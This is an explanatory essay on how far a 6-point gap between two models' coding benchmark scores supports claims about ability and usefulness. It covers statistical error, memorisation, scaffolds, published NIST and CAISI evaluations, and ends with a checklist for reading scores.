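| Overlap between the tasks A and B solved | What chance would produce | Assumed |
| Tasks that A had memorised | 25, all solved | Assumed |
| Tasks that B had memorised | 0 | Assumed |
| Uncertainty in the gap from the scaffold | 4 points if the scaffolds differ, 1.5 if they are the same | Assumed |
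| Standard deviation of scores among comparable models | 10 points | Assumed |
| Correlation of coding score with general ability | 0.8 | Assumed |
| Correlation of general ability with usefulness | 0.7 | Assumed |

The assumed values are plausible, but none describes a real pair of models. Readers who doubt a value can change it and redo the calculations.

### From the totals to coding ability

If the grading was right, A did solve more of these tasks. Whether it would do so again depends only on how much the results vary between runs. If each model has an even chance on 100 tasks and always gets the same result on the other 400, the number it solves has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.25) = 5 tasks, or 1 point. The standard error of the gap is then 1.4 points, less than a quarter of the 6-point gap.

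The lead is less certain if the claim covers other tasks of the same kind. NIST's *New Report*, which presents the institute's February 2026 statistical guidance, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions ("benchmark accuracy") from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions ("generalized accuracy"). NIST's analysis of GPQA Diamond shows that two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy also depend on which questions happened to be in the test.

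The 6-point gap in generalized accuracy between A and B has a standard error of about 3.0 points if we treat the two scores as independent, so the gap is only two standard errors. The actual standard error depends on how many tasks both A and B solved, which we can't work out from the totals alone. It would be 1.1 points if A solved everything that B solved, and 3.6 points if the tasks they solved overlapped as little as possible.

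If A had memorised 25 of the tasks, its score on the other 475 would be 325 correct, or 68.4%. If B's score on those 475 is still 64%, the gap shrinks to 4.4 points, or about 1.5 standard errors. The gap could be anywhere from 1.1 points, if B failed all 25 memorised tasks, to 6.3 points, if B solved them all. An evaluator with the results for each task could drop the 25 tasks for both models and calculate the actual gap. For memorisation to account for the whole lead, with B still at 64% on the remaining tasks, A would have to have memorised about 83 tasks, or one in six.

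The scaffold can matter more than either of these. If the developer ran A in its own product and B in a standard scaffold, the assumed 4 points of extra uncertainty raise the standard error to 5.0 points, and the lead is less than one standard error. If both models ran in the same scaffold, much of that error cancels, so the standard error is 3.4 points and the lead is 1.3 standard errors. An auditor who began with no opinion about the two models could then be about 90% confident that A is better at tasks of this kind.

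Drawing conclusions about coding in general is a further step, and it can be unreliable, as a real case shows. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI centre, tested five models on two coding benchmarks for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). One was a 489-problem version of SWE-bench Verified, and the other was PortBench, a private test of rewriting command-line tools in a different programming language.

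| Model | SWE-bench Verified | PortBench |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 41.7 ± 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 43.8 ± 5.4 |

Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 6.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, almost exactly A's lead over B, and trailed it by 17.3 points on PortBench. Even if the errors are independent, these gaps are 2.6 and 3.6 standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation for the reversal. Opus 4.8 may have benefited from familiarity with the public tasks, or GPT-5.5 may be better at rewriting tools. Eight of the ten pairs of models were in the same order on both benchmarks. The other exception was GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek, whose reversal was well within the error. Both reversed pairs had neighbouring scores on SWE-bench Verified.

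### From coding ability to usefulness

For the remaining links, the auditor has only the two assumed correlations. Suppose that a proxy and its target are jointly normal with a correlation of r, and that two models' readings are Δ standard deviations apart. The chance that the model with the higher reading also has more of the target quantity is

Φ(rΔ / √(2(1 − r²)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations. With scores that vary by 10 points between models, A's corrected lead of 4.4 points makes Δ equal to 0.44. At a correlation of 0.8, the chance that A has more general ability than B is 66%.

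If the product rule holds, the correlation between coding score and usefulness is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the chance that A is more useful falls to 58%. Without assuming that rule, the same two correlations allow the correlation between coding score and usefulness to be anywhere from about 0.13 to 0.99, so the chance that A is more useful could be as low as 52% or as high as 98%.

| Claim | Does it survive? |
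|---|---|
| A solved more of these tasks | Yes, if the grading was right |
| A is probably better at coding | Yes for similar tasks, at about 90% with the same scaffold, but less surely for coding as a whole |
| A is generally more capable | Only as a weak bet, at 66% |
| A will be more useful | Barely, at 58% with the product rule |
| A is 9% more capable | No |

The 9% comes from dividing 70 by 64. But A also failed 150 tasks to B's 180, which is 17% fewer. A's odds of success were 70 to 30 and B's were 64 to 36, so A's odds were 31% higher. All three percentages correctly describe the same results, but the results give no reason to treat any one of them as the percentage by which ability differs. This also matters for quantitative risk analysis. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* points out that its tools require variables with a known type of scale. An engineer who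 put "9% more capable" into such a calculation would get a precise answer with no clear meaning.

### Fixing the weakest link

The auditor's calculation also shows that strengthening the last link, between general ability and usefulness, would help more than making the scores more precise. Even if a developer responded to doubts about the 6-point gap by adding thousands of tasks, and this removed all chance error from the scores, the correlation between coding score and general ability would rise only from 0.80 to 0.82, and the correlation with usefulness from 0.56 to 0.57. Raising the last link from 0.7 to 0.8 would increase the correlation with usefulness to 0.64.

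The weakest link depends on the claim. For a company that wants its bugs fixed, the weakest link is the one from general ability to usefulness, and the company can avoid it by trying both models on its own bugs. If one model succeeds and the other fails on 14% of bugs, and A's true fix rate is 6 percentage points higher than B's, the company needs about 300 bugs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With two fixes per bug and 40 minutes to review each fix, reviewing all 600 would take 400 hours, or ten weeks of one engineer's time. A company that can't spare that time probably has little to gain from identifying the better model, and can reasonably choose on price.

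The weakest link in the claim that A is better at coding may be memorisation, and the remedy is new, private tasks, which are expensive. On an Epoch AI podcast, the host described spending millions of dollars on benchmarks that models saturate within a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking team, agreed that some benchmarks take six months to build before they have a single sample task. Burnham recommends first giving a current model one such task by hand, which takes little work and would show whether the benchmark is likely to be too easy by the time it is finished.

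### Adding an independent route

A second line of evidence helps most when it could fail for different reasons than the first. Suppose a randomized trial, in which people work with A or with B, also gives a 66% chance that A is better. With even prior odds, each result multiplies the odds by 1.94. If the two results are independent, the odds become 3.8 to 1, or 79%. If the second result comes from another coding benchmark with the same scaffold and the same kind of leaked tasks, the probability may stay close to 66%.

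Trials of this kind are called human uplift studies when they measure how much AI improves people's ability to do something, compared with the tools they would otherwise use. They need no assumption about what a benchmark measures, but they have other problems. In METR's second trial, for example, some developers refused to work without AI. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about the problems that arise at each stage of a study. The solutions they describe include shared libraries of tasks and evaluation software with fixed versions, which would make trials easier to compare. Few evaluators can afford to run a trial for every new model, and the results of a slow trial may be about a model that nobody uses any more.

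### Finding anchors for AI ability

Evaluators have only partial substitutes for an anchor whose value does not depend on the benchmark, and each helps with a different link.

A laboratory can check its set-up by running a model with published weights. If its score differs from everyone else's, something in its harness is probably wrong. CAISI made a similar check with GLM-5.2, reproducing the developer's scores on GPQA Diamond and the 2026 AIME mathematics exam before relying on its own set-up. The check takes only a few extra runs, but it would miss an error that both organisations made, and it provides no information about ability.

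To anchor a test for memorisation, someone could train two copies of a model, one on a known number of the benchmark's tasks and one on none. The difference between their scores would show how much seeing the tasks raised the score. For the strongest models, only the developers could do this, and they would have to pay for extra training to produce evidence that might lower their models' scores.

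Human performance is an imperfect measure of a task's difficulty. NIST estimated how difficult GPQA Diamond's questions were for 22 models and found that its estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. Human data are also scarcer for longer tasks. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI helped build MirrorCode, in which a model has to recreate a program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The size of the original program, which can range from ten lines to millions, gives a rough scale of difficulty that doesn't require testing any models. Adamczewski guessed that an unaided engineer would need several weeks to recreate a program of about 16,000 lines, and called the guess "extremely speculative".

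Results in real work, such as merged code or measured savings, could anchor the last link if people collect them for enough models. General ability has no anchor, because the two values Epoch AI chose for its index only fix the units.

*Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on CAISI's research blog, treats much of this as unsolved. Its open questions include which baselines are appropriate, how well measures of general problem-solving predict performance on specific tasks, and how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards. Physicists had to build their anchors too, so AI may not always lack them. But a thermometer's fixed points stayed the same while people improved the instruments, whereas AI models and the work people give them change within months.

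### Cheaper repairs

Stating the shared errors takes little more than the time to list them. Suppose an evaluator compares A and B on five coding benchmarks with one scaffold. The gap between A and B on each benchmark has an independent error of 3 points, and the scaffold adds an error of 2 points that all five gaps share. The average gap is then uncertain by 2.4 points, but treating all the errors as independent would give 1.6. Astronomers entered their shared errors as covariances when they combined different methods of measuring the Hubble constant, but AI evaluators have hardly begun to do this. NIST has tried combining many indicators in a "measurement tree" in a pilot evaluation called ARIA, and says it is still developing ways to capture and propagate uncertainty.

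Fixing the analysis in advance protects against selection, which can produce a lead from noise alone. If A and B were equally good, and a developer compared them on ten benchmarks with a standard error of 3 points on each comparison, A's largest lead would average about 4.6 points, slightly more than the corrected gap of 4.4.

CAISI (2026) chose the benchmarks for its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had selected for its own report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's benchmarks it was closest to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The model trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-bench Verified and by 16 on the private PortBench.

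A choice made in advance can still favor one model over another. DeepSeek beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks, including all three in mathematics, so its overall position depends on how much weight each subject gets. CAISI weighted its five subjects equally, which is reasonable, but other weightings are possible. CAISI is also a US government body that was comparing American and Chinese models, and outsiders cannot check its results on the private benchmark it wrote. The evaluation is good evidence that DeepSeek's own selection was flattering, but weaker evidence that the lag is exactly eight months.

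Publishing the set-up takes the least work of these repairs, but it comes last because it lets other people find errors without removing any. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gives the version of the weights, the chips, the source of the sampling settings and the wording of a prompt from the model's developer. Without that prompt, scores on the mathematics benchmarks were 5–10% lower. An outsider who had only the scores could easily have mistaken a difference in prompts for a difference in mathematical ability.

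### What official bodies ask for

NIST's guidance is voluntary and most developed for the early links. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. In the statistical guidance that followed in February, NIST asks evaluators to state which kind of accuracy they are estimating and what they assume about the data.

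The guidance also demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. It gives narrower margins of error than simple averaging if its extra assumptions hold, and it can separate variation between questions from variation between repeated attempts at the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks. On the task that involved reading small tables, the models were fairly consistent when given the same question again, but did much better on some questions than on others. On the task that involved judging logical arguments, more of the variation came from repeated attempts at the same question. This distinction can help a company decide how to use A. If A's 70% means that it always fixes certain kinds of bug and never fixes others, the company can learn which bugs to give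 it. If A has a 70% chance of fixing each bug, the company can let it try again, provided that someone can recognise a good fix.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a group of government bodies that evaluate AI. Its ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. In July 2026 it published *Best Practice* (2026), which advises outside evaluators to define what they want to measure before they start, and to record whether each benchmark measures it directly, is related to it in theory, or predicts some outcome. Evaluators are also advised to check that the benchmark has enough items to detect the differences they care about, and to compare automatic grading with human judgement on a sample. The network warns that deciding to automate can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily. It also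 notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evidence that evaluation results are valid within the test, hold outside it, and can be reproduced.

An evaluator could follow all this advice and still draw the wrong conclusion about A and B, because the network's advice doesn't cover how to interpret results. It also leaves out uplift studies and, for the most part, tests of agents.

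NIST has since started working on other links. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that researchers can contribute new datasets and receive comparisons of leading models in return. Keeping the data hidden addresses memorisation, and accepting contributions spreads the work of producing new items among people who want the results. But Defense One (2026) reports that AITE is starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it won't settle a dispute about coding soon.

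In August, NIST published TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing the effects of AI systems in actual use. In November it released a draft on measuring uplift, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The "SI" in the title of the announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new name for AI under an executive order that Dinner describes in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (2026). Guidance on uplift could make trials more comparable, which would help with the link to usefulness, but the trials would still need funding.

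### A checklist for reading a published score

1. What result would prove the claim false? If there is no clear answer, rewrite the claim so that it names the tasks and the conditions.
2. Is the gap larger than chance? For scores around 65%, with only the totals to go on, a gap should be at least 6 points on 500 tasks, or 10 points on 200.
3. Did both models have the same scaffold, tools, time and token limits? If not, a gap of a few points may have nothing to do with the models.
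4. Could either model have seen the tasks in training or looked up the answers? Look for results on new or private tasks of the same kind.
5. Who chose the benchmarks, and did they choose before or after seeing the scores?
6. Do the supporting results come from different methods, or do they share tasks, a scaffold or a grader?
7. Has anyone compared scores on this benchmark with results in the work that matters to you, using models about as close together as these?
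8. Does the claim include a percentage or a word such as "twice"? Find out what the number counts, and don't read it as an amount of ability.
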